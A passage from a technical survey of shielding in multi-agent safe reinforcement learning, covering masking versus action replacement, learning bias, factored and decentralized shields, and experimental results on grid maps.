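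Many of these states were redundant. After Melcer and colleagues removed duplicates and states that could never occur, each relative position in the grid shield corresponded to one state. The reduced shield allowed an average of 23.3 of the 25 joint actions. But this reduction comes after the computer has built and solved the large game, so it doesn't help if the game is too big to solve.

A joint shield can also become impractical to compute because the model has too many states. Brorholt and colleagues consider a line of ten cars in which every car but the first must keep a safe distance from the one in front. Each car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. If the model records speeds in steps of 2 metres per second and distances in whole metres, it has more than 10³² states, and the nine controlled cars have 19,683 joint actions. Instead of a joint shield, Brorholt and colleagues compute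 a separate shield for each car.

Hidden information also makes the problem harder, because the shield must keep the agent safe in every state consistent with the agent's observations. According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), standard methods for this case often fail beyond 10,000 states. Combining shields for parts of the problem raised this limit by a factor of about 100.

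Leaving out features that do not matter for safety, such as the drone's destination, can greatly shrink the model when the state is fully observable. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, though they expect real applications to involve far more states.

Newer software mostly makes shields easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* introduces TempestPy, a Python library that takes a model, a safety specification and a risk threshold, and calculates the risk of every action in every state. With a threshold of 0, it allows only actions without risk. If no action in a state meets the threshold, it allows the least risky ones. It can also generate the model automatically for a family of grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents.

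TempestPy also handles games with several players. The designer names the group of players that the shield protects, and TempestPy computes the shield for the worst case, in which all the others act together to cause a violation. Only one player moves in each state, so the designer has to break simultaneous actions into turns. The library lists every state individually, which limits it to small models. Its developers plan to use a more compact representation and to generate models for PettingZoo, a collection of multi-agent environments.

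## How blocked actions change what agents learn

A shield keeps agents safe whatever actions they propose, but it also affects what they learn because it changes what happens after each proposal. It may rule out the best policy. The learning algorithm may credit the wrong action for a result, and an agent may never learn to avoid dangers that the shield always removed.

### Masking and replacement

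When an agent chooses from a list of actions, its policy usually starts with a score for each one, which a neural network computes from the state. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of action i, its probability is

π(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

To mask an action, the programmer sets its score to minus infinity before this step, or in practice to a very large negative number.

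Suppose a policy gives actions A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a shield forbids A. Masking rescales the other two, so the probabilities become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. A post-posed shield leaves the policy unchanged and replaces A whenever the policy picks it. If the shield always runs B instead, the actions run with probabilities 0, 0.8 and 0.2.

Both methods are safe, but they give the agent different experience. Masking keeps the ratio of B to C at 3 to 2, whereas this replacement rule makes it 4 to 1, so the agent tries C less often and learns less about it. If the shield instead picks a random allowed action, the agent takes B with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.45. It explores more evenly but makes less use of what it has learned.

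Replacement also raises the question of which action the learning algorithm should record. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four options:

- the proposed action, with the reward that followed the executed one
- the proposed action, with that reward minus a penalty
- the executed action, with its reward
- both the executed action with its reward and the proposed action with a penalty.

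The last option adds an artificial experience, because the agent never carried out the proposed action. Alshiekh and colleagues extend this idea by letting the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield runs the highest-ranked safe action, and the agent can learn about every action on the list. With three ranked actions, it can make up to four updates in one step. On a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only a learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties for blocked ones found the optimal path.

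Penalties are harder to interpret with several agents. In the corridor, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shield penalises orange for trying to step left while blue stays, but the same step is safe if blue steps left too. If orange records only its own action, the average penalty it learns for stepping left depends on how often blue stays.

### Which action gets the credit

Policy-gradient methods raise the scores of actions that led to high returns. If the algorithm credits action a with return R, the update for a softmax policy changes the score of a in proportion to R × (1 − π(a)), and the score of every other action i in proportion to −R × π(i). On average, these updates increase the expected return, provided that the actions occur with the probabilities in the formula, a condition that a shield can violate.

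In the example, let B earn a return of 1 and C a return of 2, with the episode ending after one action. The algorithm should shift probability from B to C. The table shows the average change in each score, leaving out the learning rate:

| How the algorithm learns | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, using the masked probabilities | 0 | −0.24 | +0.24 |
| Masking, using the original probabilities | −0.70 | +0.18 | +0.52 |
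| Replacement by B, crediting the proposed action | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.16 |
| Replacement by B, crediting the executed action with its original probability | −0.60 | +0.44 | +0.16 |

In the last row, B runs with probability 0.8, and each run changes the scores by (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2). C runs with probability 0.2, and each run changes them by 2 × (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8). The weighted sum is (−0.60, +0.44, +0.16). B's score rises more than C's, although B is only half as good, because the shield raises B's probability from 0.3 to 0.8.

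The bias also depends on where the zero point of the returns is set, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every return should not affect what the agent learns. On average, it does not change the update when the algorithm uses the masked probabilities or credits the proposed action, but in the last row it changes the update by a further (−5, +5, 0). The bias shrinks as the probability of A falls, because the shield intervenes less often, but by then the policy may strongly favour B.

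*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that masking avoids this problem if the update uses the masked probabilities. In any given state, masking either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the update is a true policy gradient of the masked policy. A masked action's score receives no update, so the first row has a zero for A.

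Methods based on *Q-learning* have less trouble with replacement. They estimate the value of each action in each state and choose actions with high estimates. Because these methods are *off-policy*, they can learn from actions that their current policy did not select, so they can record the executed action. But they also need the mask when they estimate the value of the next state. Suppose an action earns 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the best allowed action in the next state has an estimated value of 3. The new estimate should be 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. If a forbidden action there has a mistaken estimate of 5, an algorithm that ignores the mask gets 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The agent will never discover the mistake, because it never takes the forbidden action.

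Krasowski and colleagues compared the recording options on a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Recording the proposed action with a penalty worked best. Recording the executed action lowered performance when the shield replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. The drop was prominent in PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that assumes its data come from the current policy. Recording the executed action helped when the shield moved an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, which usually changes the action less. Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording the executed action only for off-policy methods, and warn that a constant penalty may need tuning or fail in other tasks.

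In the same experiments, replacement did better on average than masking. This is weak evidence about masks for actions chosen from a list, because most of the tests involved continuous actions, such as the thrust of a rotor. For these, Krasowski and colleagues had to use a simple mask that maps all actions into a box within the safe set.

### Masks compared with penalties

A designer can also leave forbidden actions available and penalise agents for choosing them. *VAM* (2026), a case study in chess, treats such a penalty as a soft mask, which becomes hard only as the penalty grows without limit. In practice, large penalties can stop an agent from learning its task.

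Huang and Ontañón compared masking invalid actions with penalizing them in a small real-time strategy game where an agent earns points by harvesting resources. For each action, the agent must select the cell of a unit to command, and usually only two cells contain one. A random choice of cell is valid with probability 0.125 on a 4 by 4 map but only 0.0034 on a 24 by 24 map. PPO with a mask reached the target return of 40 on every map, after 9% of the training steps on the smallest and 18% on the largest. They also trained agents without a mask, using penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action. These agents reached a return of 40 only on the smallest map with a penalty of 0.01, and no average return exceeded 1 on the larger maps. With a penalty of 1 on the smallest map, agents stopped making invalid choices but harvested nothing.

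Huang and Ontañón also tried masking actions while using the original probabilities in the update, as in the second row of the table. The return still reached 40 or more on three maps and 38.5 on the largest, so a biased update does not always ruin learning. However, the policy changed much more at each update, and reaching the target on the largest map took 49% of the training steps instead of 18%. They suspect that learning would be harmed more on harder tasks.

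Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identified another reason why learning without a mask goes wrong. In the dungeon game Craftax, an agent has 43 actions, and one of them, "descend", works only on a staircase. Each time the agent tries it elsewhere, the update lowers its score. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, this also lowers the score on staircases that the agent has not reached yet. Zabounidis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the probability of the action in such a state is at most

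e^(−K) / n,

where n is the number of actions and K is the sum of the effects that all earlier updates have had on that state. The proof assumes that the network's internal description of each state stays fixed, which is not true of a network in training. Their measurements nevertheless showed the predicted decline. The probability of descending when on a staircase started at 1/43, or about 0.023, and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it remained between about 0.5 and 1.

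The agents without a mask eventually closed much of the gap with the masked agents. With the largest of three network designs, they reached an average return of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for masked agents. With the smallest, they reached 26.9, compared with 30.4. In this game, the mask therefore mainly saved training time. Updates that use the original probabilities under a mask may cause similar suppression, since they also lower the forbidden action's score, by 0.70 in the example.

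### One learner under a fixed shield

Alshiekh and colleagues showed that a single learner with a fixed shield still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which each state combines an environment state with a shield state. A pre-posed shield removes actions from this process. A post-posed shield leaves unsafe actions available but gives each one the same effect as its replacement. Any algorithm that is guaranteed to find an optimal policy in ordinary Markov decision processes will therefore also find one in the shielded process.

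The argument holds only if the learner has access to the shield's state. In the hot-water tank, for example, a learner that observes only the water level and not the time since the last switch can't predict whether "close" will close the valve. If the shield's decisions depend only on the current state of the environment, as in the corridor, the learner needs no extra information.

The replacement rule must also stay the same throughout training. It can be random, as long as the probabilities are fixed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests, as one option, replacing an unsafe action with the safe action the agent currently values most. This interferes less with the agent's plans, but the replacement changes as the agent learns, so the argument doesn't directly apply. A shield learned during training breaks the same condition.

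The learner finds the best policy the shield permits, which may be worse than the best safe policy. Suppose that blue in cell 3 of the corridor wants to reach cell 1, and orange in cell 4 wants to reach cell 2. If both step left twice, they arrive safely. But a shield that records only the gap between them forbids them to step left together while they are adjacent, so orange has to wait one step and arrives after three steps instead of two. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return falls from 9 to 8.1. More training will not recover the difference, but a more precise abstraction would.

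A shield can also make learning faster, because the agent wastes less time on bad options. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that starts by choosing one of three regions. One is a dead end, one is dangerous, and only the third reliably leads to the goal. An agent that chooses at random explores the useful region in a third of its episodes, but in every episode if a shield blocks the other two.

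*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compares shielded and unshielded agents in grid worlds, averaging results over five runs. In one grid, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively. In a second grid, where agents could slip into lava, the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

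### Several learners

The convergence argument covers several agents only if one learner chooses all their actions and maximises one common reward, because the joint action can then be treated as a single agent's action. When each agent learns separately, the other agents' policies can still change even if the shield is fixed.

A centralized shield can add to the problem, because what it does to one agent's proposal depends on what the others propose. Suppose blue and orange stand next to each other in the corridor, and the shield makes both stay whenever their combined proposal is unsafe. When blue proposes to step right, it moves only if orange steps right too. While orange chooses among its three actions at random, blue's proposal succeeds one time in three. Once orange has learned to walk right, blue's proposal always succeeds. So from blue's point of view, the shield's replacement rule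 changes as orange learns, even though the shield itself stays the same.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had no general convergence proof, so they tested their shields by experiment on four grid maps where two agents had to reach their targets. Each agent received a reward of 100 for arriving and penalties of 1 for every move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for colliding with the other agent.

On these maps, larger collision penalties failed to prevent collisions between agents trained with independent Q-learning. Larger penalties also lengthened the agents' trips, and on two maps, MIT and SUNY, the agents stopped trying to reach their targets. The agents did better with CQ-learning, in which they act independently except where they detect conflicts. With this method, even a fairly small penalty quickly reduced collisions, but not reliably to zero.

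A penalty for collisions can be too small to prevent them or so large that the agent stops moving. Suppose a trip is worth 90 to an agent, and one trip in ten involves a collision whatever route it takes. If the penalty is below 900, the trip is still worth making and the agent accepts the collisions. Above 900, it does better by staying where it is. No penalty makes it both arrive and avoid every collision unless there is a route without risk. Alshiekh and colleagues saw a similar effect with a single agent on a 9 by 9 grid, where a large penalty for unsafe actions kept an unshielded learner from reaching the maximum reward that a shielded learner reached.

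ElSayed-Aly and colleagues then combined CQ-learning with a centralized shield. The table shows the results after 1,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs:

| Map | Shortest route | Steps without shield | Steps with shield | Reward without shield | Reward with shield | Collisions without shield | Collisions with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 0.40 | 0 |
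| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 0.20 | 0 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 0.90 | 0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 0.30 | 0 |

With the shield, agents never collided, as the proof guarantees. Rewards were higher on three maps and slightly lower on Pentagon. The improvement was large only on MIT, where independent Q-learning without a shield did even better, with a reward of 77.33, an average of 20.84 steps and no collisions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable. The results are consistent with that, but they come from maps with only two agents, and the choice of learning algorithm sometimes mattered more than the shield.

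### Taking the mask or shield away

An agent that trains with a mask doesn't need to learn which actions are forbidden. In the example with actions A, B and C, updates that use the masked probabilities raise C's score and lower B's by the same amount, but don't change A's. If training continues until the masked policy chooses C with probability 0.9 and the operator then removes the mask, the agent will choose the forbidden action A with probability 0.38. In a neural network, updates for other states may raise or lower A's score.

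When Huang and Ontañón removed the masks from their trained agents, the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. On the largest map, the agents selected a cell without a unit about 150 times per episode, out of at most 200 steps. They still did much better on the three larger maps than agents trained with penalties.

When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask from their trained agents, the average return in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Even in a much simpler corridor task, where masked agents had reached almost the maximum return of 1, it fell to between 0.1 and 0.3. The researchers attribute the drop to training with a mask, which gives the network no signal to help it tell states where an action is valid from states where it isn't.

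One remedy is to train the network to predict the mask as well, and to use its predictions when the real mask is unavailable. The predictor's training gives more weight to mistakes that would change the agent's behaviour most. With predicted masks, agents trained this way achieved a return of 43.2, about the same as agents trained without a mask. Without the weighting, the return was only 21.2. The weighted predictor was right 99% of the time, which may be enough for a game, where an invalid action usually just wastes a turn. As a replacement for a shield, it would offer no guarantee, because the 1% could include an action that causes a crash.

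Post-posed shields create the same dependence. Alshiekh and colleagues note that if an agent proposes an unsafe action and receives the reward for the safe action that replaces it, the optimal policy may well include unsafe proposals, since the shield always replaces them. Penalising unsafe proposals discourages them but does not guarantee that the final policy excludes them. In both cases, the shield has to remain in place after training.

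An operator may still want to remove a shield that is too cautious if the dangers it prevents are unfortunate but not critical. Carr and colleagues found that agents could learn to imitate a shield if it was phased out slowly, and that they kept the better performance they had gained from training with it. This result is experimental, and the safety proof no longer applies once the shield is removed.

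In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents that trained with a shield performed better than agents that received one afterwards, because they had learned a nearly optimal policy within its limits. The others may have learned an unsafe policy that conflicts with the shield, so its interventions can hurt their performance more.

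## Splitting one shield among agents that cannot communicate

Under a centralized shield, every agent must report its intended action at every step and wait for an answer before it moves. In 2022, Melcer and colleagues explained why giving each agent its own copy of the shield is not enough to make these messages unnecessary.

An agent's safe actions can depend on what the others choose at the same moment. If a rule requires an even number of agents to take a certain action, an agent that decides alone can't tell whether its own choice will make the number even or odd. In the corridor, blue may step right from its starting cell only if orange steps right too, and blue finds out what orange did only after moving.

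The other problem affects shields with memory, whose state can depend on actions that an agent never sees. Suppose several agents each control a water valve, and every agent can see the flow through all the valves but not their settings. Water doesn't always flow through an open valve, so if none comes through the orange agent's valve, the blue agent can't tell whether that valve is closed. The blue agent's copy of the shield may then be in the wrong state and allow the wrong actions.

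### Smaller shields for parts of the map

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first split shields because they could not compute a centralized shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. Each of their *factored shields* guards one region of the state space, whichever agents are there. In the corridor, one shield could guard cells 1 to 3 and another cells 4 to 6.

An agent needs the approval of both shields when it is in a *border state*, where its next move would take it into another region. If orange wants to move from cell 4 to cell 3, the software turns this into a request to leave the right-hand shield and a request to join the left-hand one. Each shield checks the actions and requests in its own region and replaces unsafe ones with a default action, which here is to stay. Orange moves only if both shields accept. If blue stays in cell 3, the left-hand shield rejects the request and orange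 stays in cell 4.

The right-hand shield has to allow for such a refusal. Suppose a third agent, green, stands in cell 5 and tries to follow orange. A shield for the whole corridor could let all three agents step left together. The right-hand shield cannot guarantee that orange will leave cell 4, so it makes green wait a step. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give delays at the borders as one reason factored shields sometimes lead to worse policies than centralized ones.

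On the four grid maps, each block of 3 by 3 cells had its own shield. The two agents never collided, and their trips averaged 0.3 to 2.1 steps longer than with a centralized shield. The reward was a little lower on three maps. On the MIT map it fell from 73.94 to 37.96, although trips there were only 1.6 steps longer.

The advantage of factored shields appears with more agents. In the two navigation tasks with four agents, learners with factored shields had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes, while unshielded learners had about 207 in the first task and 14,419 in the second. Rewards were similar in the first task, but the unshielded agents earned more in the second. The penalty for a collision there was only 1, and these agents had about 0.7 collisions per episode, so colliding may have reduced their reward less than going around each other would have.

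Factored shields still require communication, because agents in a region must submit their actions to its shield, and neighbouring shields must compare their decisions. The designer also has to choose the regions, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did by hand.

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) replaces fixed regions with shields that follow the agents. Each agent starts with its own *dynamic shield*, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. At every step, an algorithm groups the agents, for example by position. If agents come close together, their shields merge into one that checks their joint actions, so there is no border between them to cause delays. When the agents move apart, the merged shield splits. The algorithm computes a new shield when an agent is about to leave the states its shield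 covers, or when the k steps are over.

In grid worlds with four agents, dynamic and factored shields both prevented all collisions, but agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps. Xiao and colleagues also tested up to 12 agents in an unbounded environment with momentum, where factored shields are impossible because they would have to be computed for the entire space in advance. In one task, 12 agents trained with only a penalty for collisions collided an average of 38.2 times during testing and had an average return of −141. With dynamic shields, they had no collisions and a return of −129. Control barrier functions, a method from control engineering, also prevented all collisions. With these, 12 agents had a lower return than with dynamic shields, at −138, but four agents did slightly better.

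If all the agents gather in one place, the dynamic shields merge into a centralized shield, with the computing time that requires. Xiao and colleagues did not analyse how the computing time grows. Their safety proof covers the k steps for which a shield is valid, but does not show that the next shield will have a safe action available. Near the end of its k steps, a shield covers only the next step or two, so, like the simple filter for the braking vehicle, it may let the agents reach a state in which a crash is unavoidable. Computing a new shield at every step, with a large enough k, would close this gap in the proof but take more computing time.

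### One shield per agent

Melcer and colleagues did without messages altogether. In their method, each agent has an individual shield, which tells it what it may do without any information about the others' choices. Together, the individual shields form a *decentralized shield*, which must satisfy two conditions:

- It must be *Cartesian*, which means that any combination of individually allowed actions is safe.
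- It must be *unambiguous*, which means that each agent can work out the shield's next state from its own observations, without seeing the others' actions.

Finding such a shield directly is hard in general and may even be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Melcer and colleagues therefore start from a centralized shield. If none exists, no decentralized shield exists either. Otherwise, the centralized shield can always be split trivially by prescribing a single safe joint action for every state, but this leaves the agents nothing to learn.

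Their algorithm starts from this trivial solution and adds as many actions as it can. For each shield state and each observation that is possible there, it does the following:

1. It picks any safe joint action and gives each agent a set that contains only that agent's part of it.
2. It goes through the agents in some order and considers each of their other actions in turn. For each one, it lists all the joint actions that would become possible if the agent were allowed to take it, given the sets chosen so far.
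3. It adds the action to the agent's set if all these joint actions are safe and the agents could still identify the next shield state from their next observation. Otherwise it rejects the action.

The corridor shows how this works. Blue is in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, and the centralized shield keeps track of both positions. It has only one state for each observation, so it is automatically unambiguous. These are the nine joint actions:

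| | Orange left | Orange stays | Orange right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue left** | safe | safe | safe |
| **Blue stays** | collision | safe | safe |
| **Blue right** | swap | collision | safe |

The centralized shield is not Cartesian here. It allows blue and orange to both step right or both step left, but if blue steps right and orange steps left, they try to swap places.

Suppose the algorithm starts from (stay, stay) and handles blue first. Letting blue step left adds (left, stay), which is safe. Letting it step right would add (right, stay), a collision, so the algorithm rejects that move. Blue may now step left or stay. Letting orange step left would add (left, left), which is safe, and (stay, left), a collision, so the algorithm rejects this move too. Letting orange step right adds (left, right) and (stay, right), which are both safe.

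Other starting points lead to other results:

| Starting joint action | Blue may | Orange may | Safe joint actions kept, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (stay, stay) | step left, stay | stay, step right | 4 |
| (right, right) | step left, stay, step right | step right | 3 |
| (left, left) | step left | step left, stay, step right | 3 |

In the second row, blue has the right of way, so it may do anything and orange has to step right to make room. In the third row, orange has the right of way. If the algorithm starts from (left, right), the agent it considers first gets the right of way. Melcer and colleagues suggest choosing the order at random each time, so that one agent does not have priority everywhere.

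Having the right of way does not allow an agent to trap another. Suppose orange is against the wall in cell 6 and blue is next to it in cell 5. If blue stepped right, it would hit orange whatever orange did, so the centralized shield allows no joint action in which blue steps right, and the algorithm cannot give blue that option.

The algorithm can't add another action to any of the sets in the table, but one result allows four joint actions and the others only three, so the algorithm doesn't always find the largest set. Melcer and colleagues proved that it does produce the most permissive decentralized shield if the centralized shield is already Cartesian and unambiguous. In every other case, it keeps at least one safe joint action, and the decentralized shield still enforces the original safety specification.

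When every agent observes the state, the result has the same form as a social law. The agents agree on who gives way before they start, and the protection depends on all of them using their shields.

A stricter way to split a shield would allow an action only if it is safe whatever the other agents do, so it would not depend on their shields. In the starting position, blue could then only step left and orange could only step right. If blue is in cell 1 and orange in cell 2, blue has no safe action, because orange can run into blue wherever blue goes. In three of the six benchmarks used by Adalat and colleagues, including one with warehouse robots that block each other in a queue, splitting the safety specification in this way leaves no usable shield. Melcer and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing all the agents' sets of allowed actions together. Their shields can still rule out valuable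 joint actions, but agents can recover some of these by making promises to each other.

Splitting a shield this way removes the need for messages, but the centralized shield still has to be computed first. The split itself is comparatively quick, taking less than 30 seconds for the grid maps.

### What the split costs

On the grid maps, splitting the shield lowered the average number of allowed joint actions from 23.30 to 22.07 out of 25, or about 5%. For the two particles with momentum, the average fell from 21.67 to 20.81, or about 4%. The averages count every shield state equally, however often the agents visit it. The losses occur when the agents are close together, because the decentralized shield lets at most one of them move into a contested area.

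To measure the effect on learning, Melcer and colleagues trained two agents to swap positions on the four grid maps. The agents learned independently for 2.5 million steps, with ten runs for each setting. The table shows the average return with its standard error. The number in brackets is the average number of violations in 100 test episodes without a shield. Agents with either type of shield had no violations.

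| Map | Start | Centralized shield | Decentralized shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | fixed | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 90.0 ± 0.6 (12.3) |
| ISR | random | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | 83.6 ± 1.4 (2.0) |
| MIT | fixed | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 72.8 ± 0.5 (0) |
| MIT | random | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 0.9 (0.4) |
| Pentagon | fixed | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | 89.7 ± 0.3 (4.8) |
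| Pentagon | random | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | 89.1 ± 0.3 (0.9) |
| SUNY | fixed | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.4 (0) |
| SUNY | random | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 77.3 ± 0.4 (0.4) |

Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither type of shield was consistently better. Most differences are small, but on the Pentagon map agents scored 7 to 8 points lower with the decentralized shield. With random starts, the gaps on the Pentagon and SUNY maps are both more than twice their standard errors.

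Melcer, Amato and Tripakis repeated their earlier experiment with 50 runs per setting in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024). The returns there are discounted, so they are lower throughout than before. On Pentagon with fixed starts, the 2022 method returned 31.1, against 31.9 for the centralized shield. With random starts it still trailed, at 32.4 against 39.6, though the errors were large. On SUNY with random starts, the gap disappeared. So if splitting the shield lowers returns for two agents on these maps, it does so mainly on Pentagon with random starts.

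In the task with momentum, two particles had to move around each other without colliding or drifting more than 10 units apart. Centralized and decentralized shields performed identically when the agents could observe both positions and speeds. When the agents could observe only positions, decentralized shields led to higher returns than a centralized one, at 82.8 against 70.9 for fixed starts and 80.5 against 70.8 for random starts. Without a shield, the returns were 67.8 and 33.2, and the agents violated the safety rules about 34 and 116 times, respectively, in 100 test episodes.

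Surprisingly, the more restrictive shield did better. Melcer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a decentralized shield may be easier to learn with, because whether it allows an action depends only on what the agent itself observes, not on what the other learners are currently doing. This may explain the result, but the advantage did not reappear when they repeated the experiment themselves. With random starts, the decentralized shield had a return of 26.0 and the centralized one 29.7, with standard errors above 3.

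### When agents see different things

The 2022 method requires all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information. In the corridor, each agent must know both agents' positions. Two robots on opposite sides of a wall do not meet this condition, so each needs a shield that maps its own observations to allowed actions. Together, the two shields must be safe in every state that could have produced those observations.

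Whether such shields exist is undecidable in general, so any algorithm that always finishes must sometimes report failure even when a solution exists. The 2024 method of Melcer and colleagues can fail in this way.

Like the earlier method, this one starts with a centralized shield. For every state, it chooses a *split*, which gives each agent a set of actions such that every combination of the agents' choices is safe. An agent that cannot tell several states apart may take only actions that are in its sets for all of those states. If there are none, the choice of splits has failed.

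Melcer and colleagues give an example with two agents that each choose between actions 0 and 1. In state A they must choose the same action, and in state B they must choose different ones. Agent 1 can tell the states apart, but agent 2 cannot. If the designer has agent 1 always play 0, agent 2 must play 0 in A and 1 in B, which it cannot do. If agent 2 always plays 0, agent 1 can play 0 in A and 1 in B. Each state has two possible splits, and two of the four combinations work.

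With thousands of states, a computer cannot try all the combinations. A simple version of the method picks a split for each state at random or by a fixed rule, and checks whether every agent still has an action for every observation. The more thorough version uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values of yes-or-no variables that make a logical formula true. The formula contains three kinds of requirement:

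- Every state has exactly one split.
- If a state's split excludes an action for an agent, the agent may not take that action after any observation that the state can produce.
- Every agent has at least one allowed action for every observation.

For the grid maps, the formula had 582,084 variables, and splitting the shield took 0.8 seconds.

The simple version is sometimes enough. In one test, two agents on the grid maps could see each other only within a distance of two steps. When they were further apart, they could not collide in the next step, so every action was safe in all the states an agent could not tell apart. Both versions found a shield, but the 2022 method could not handle the problem. On the ISR map with random starts, unshielded agents had an average return of 5.6 and 113 violations in 100 test episodes, while shielded agents averaged 61.1 with the simple version and 45.0 with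 the SAT version. Melcer and colleagues attribute differences between their two versions to chance. On the MIT map, agents learned almost nothing with or without a shield, so the test gives little evidence of how shielding affects returns there.

A harder test used agents that had to move at every step and could see only the adjacent cells. Each agent had a flashlight that revealed the other agent for one step if it was within five units, and then needed several steps to recharge. Only the SAT version found a shield. The shield worked better when it could also use earlier observations, because an agent that has just seen the other one knows roughly where it can be now. The shields prevented all violations. The table shows average returns on a 6 by 6 map with random starts, with the number of violations in 100 test episodes without a shield in brackets.

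| Steps to recharge | No memory | One earlier observation | Two earlier observations | Centralized shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

The less the agents can see, the more the guarantee lowers their return. With a recharge time of 6 steps, even agents whose shield uses two earlier observations score 20 points lower than unshielded agents. On a 10 by 10 map with a recharge time of 4, shielded agents with one earlier observation had a return of −55.1, compared with 49.8 for unshielded agents. But with a recharge time of 2, they did better than unshielded agents, with a return of 57.2 compared with 43.2.

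Memory also makes the formula much larger. On the 6 by 6 map, the formula had about 15,000 variables without memory, and splitting the shield took less than 0.1 seconds. With one earlier observation, it had 603,000 variables and splitting took 3 seconds. With two, it had 25.8 million variables and splitting took 273 seconds.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets the designer supply some of the missing information by describing safe behaviour as a sequence of steps, each of which lists the states the agents may enter next. The description can also contain loops and branches that depend on the current state. A program turns this description into a global shield and then into a local shield for each agent. The local shield keeps a list of the situations consistent with everything the agent has observed so far, and allows only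 the actions permitted in all of them.

This can help even agents whose observations never change. In one example, two such agents have to reach their targets on a small grid without meeting. A shield without memory cannot help them, because it has to allow the same actions at every step. Instead, the designer specifies one permitted arrangement of the agents for each of three steps, and the local shields follow the sequence by counting steps. Both agents arrive safely, but the designer has in effect scheduled their movements in advance.

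In a broader test, agents chose at random among the actions that their shields allowed. Without a shield, two agents on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles collided in 73% of runs. The least restrictive shield prevented all collisions, and both agents reached their targets in 91% of runs when they could see one cell around them. When they could see nothing, they succeeded in 30% of runs, and the shield failed in 33%, meaning that it found no action it could guarantee to be safe. With three agents, the shield failed in 41% of runs when they could see one cell around them and in 2% when they could see two. The test counts a collision only when two agents end up in the same cell, so it does not cover agents swapping cells.

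A more cautious shield, which mostly kept the agents in place, never failed, but two agents reached their targets in only about 5% of runs. Because the less restrictive shield can fail while the agents are moving, an operator would need an emergency action. The 2024 method, by contrast, reports failure before training begins. For the 2026 shields, the designer can at least estimate the risk in advance with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker that calculates the lowest and highest probability of shield failure over all the policies the agents might learn.

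## What a shield assumes about the other agents

Every multi-agent shield assumes something about what the other agents will do. The decentralized shields of Melcer and colleagues need no messages between agents, but they keep an agent safe only while every other agent uses its own shield. A stronger assumption lets a shield allow more actions, but it is easier to violate.

The game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only (1, 1) is unsafe, shows the trade-off. In the version that Adalat and colleagues use, the team earns most from (1, 0), in which agent 1 plays 1 and agent 2 plays 0. The table lists four assumptions, starting with the weakest:

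| Assumption | Joint actions that can occur | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The other agent may do anything | (0, 0) | No (1, 1), and neither agent can cause it alone |
| Agent 2 plays 1 with probability 0.05 | all four | At most a 5% chance of (1, 1) per round |
| Agent 2 has promised always to play 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0) | No (1, 1) while agent 2 keeps its promise |
| One shield checks both agents' actions | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | No (1, 1) while every action passes through the shield |

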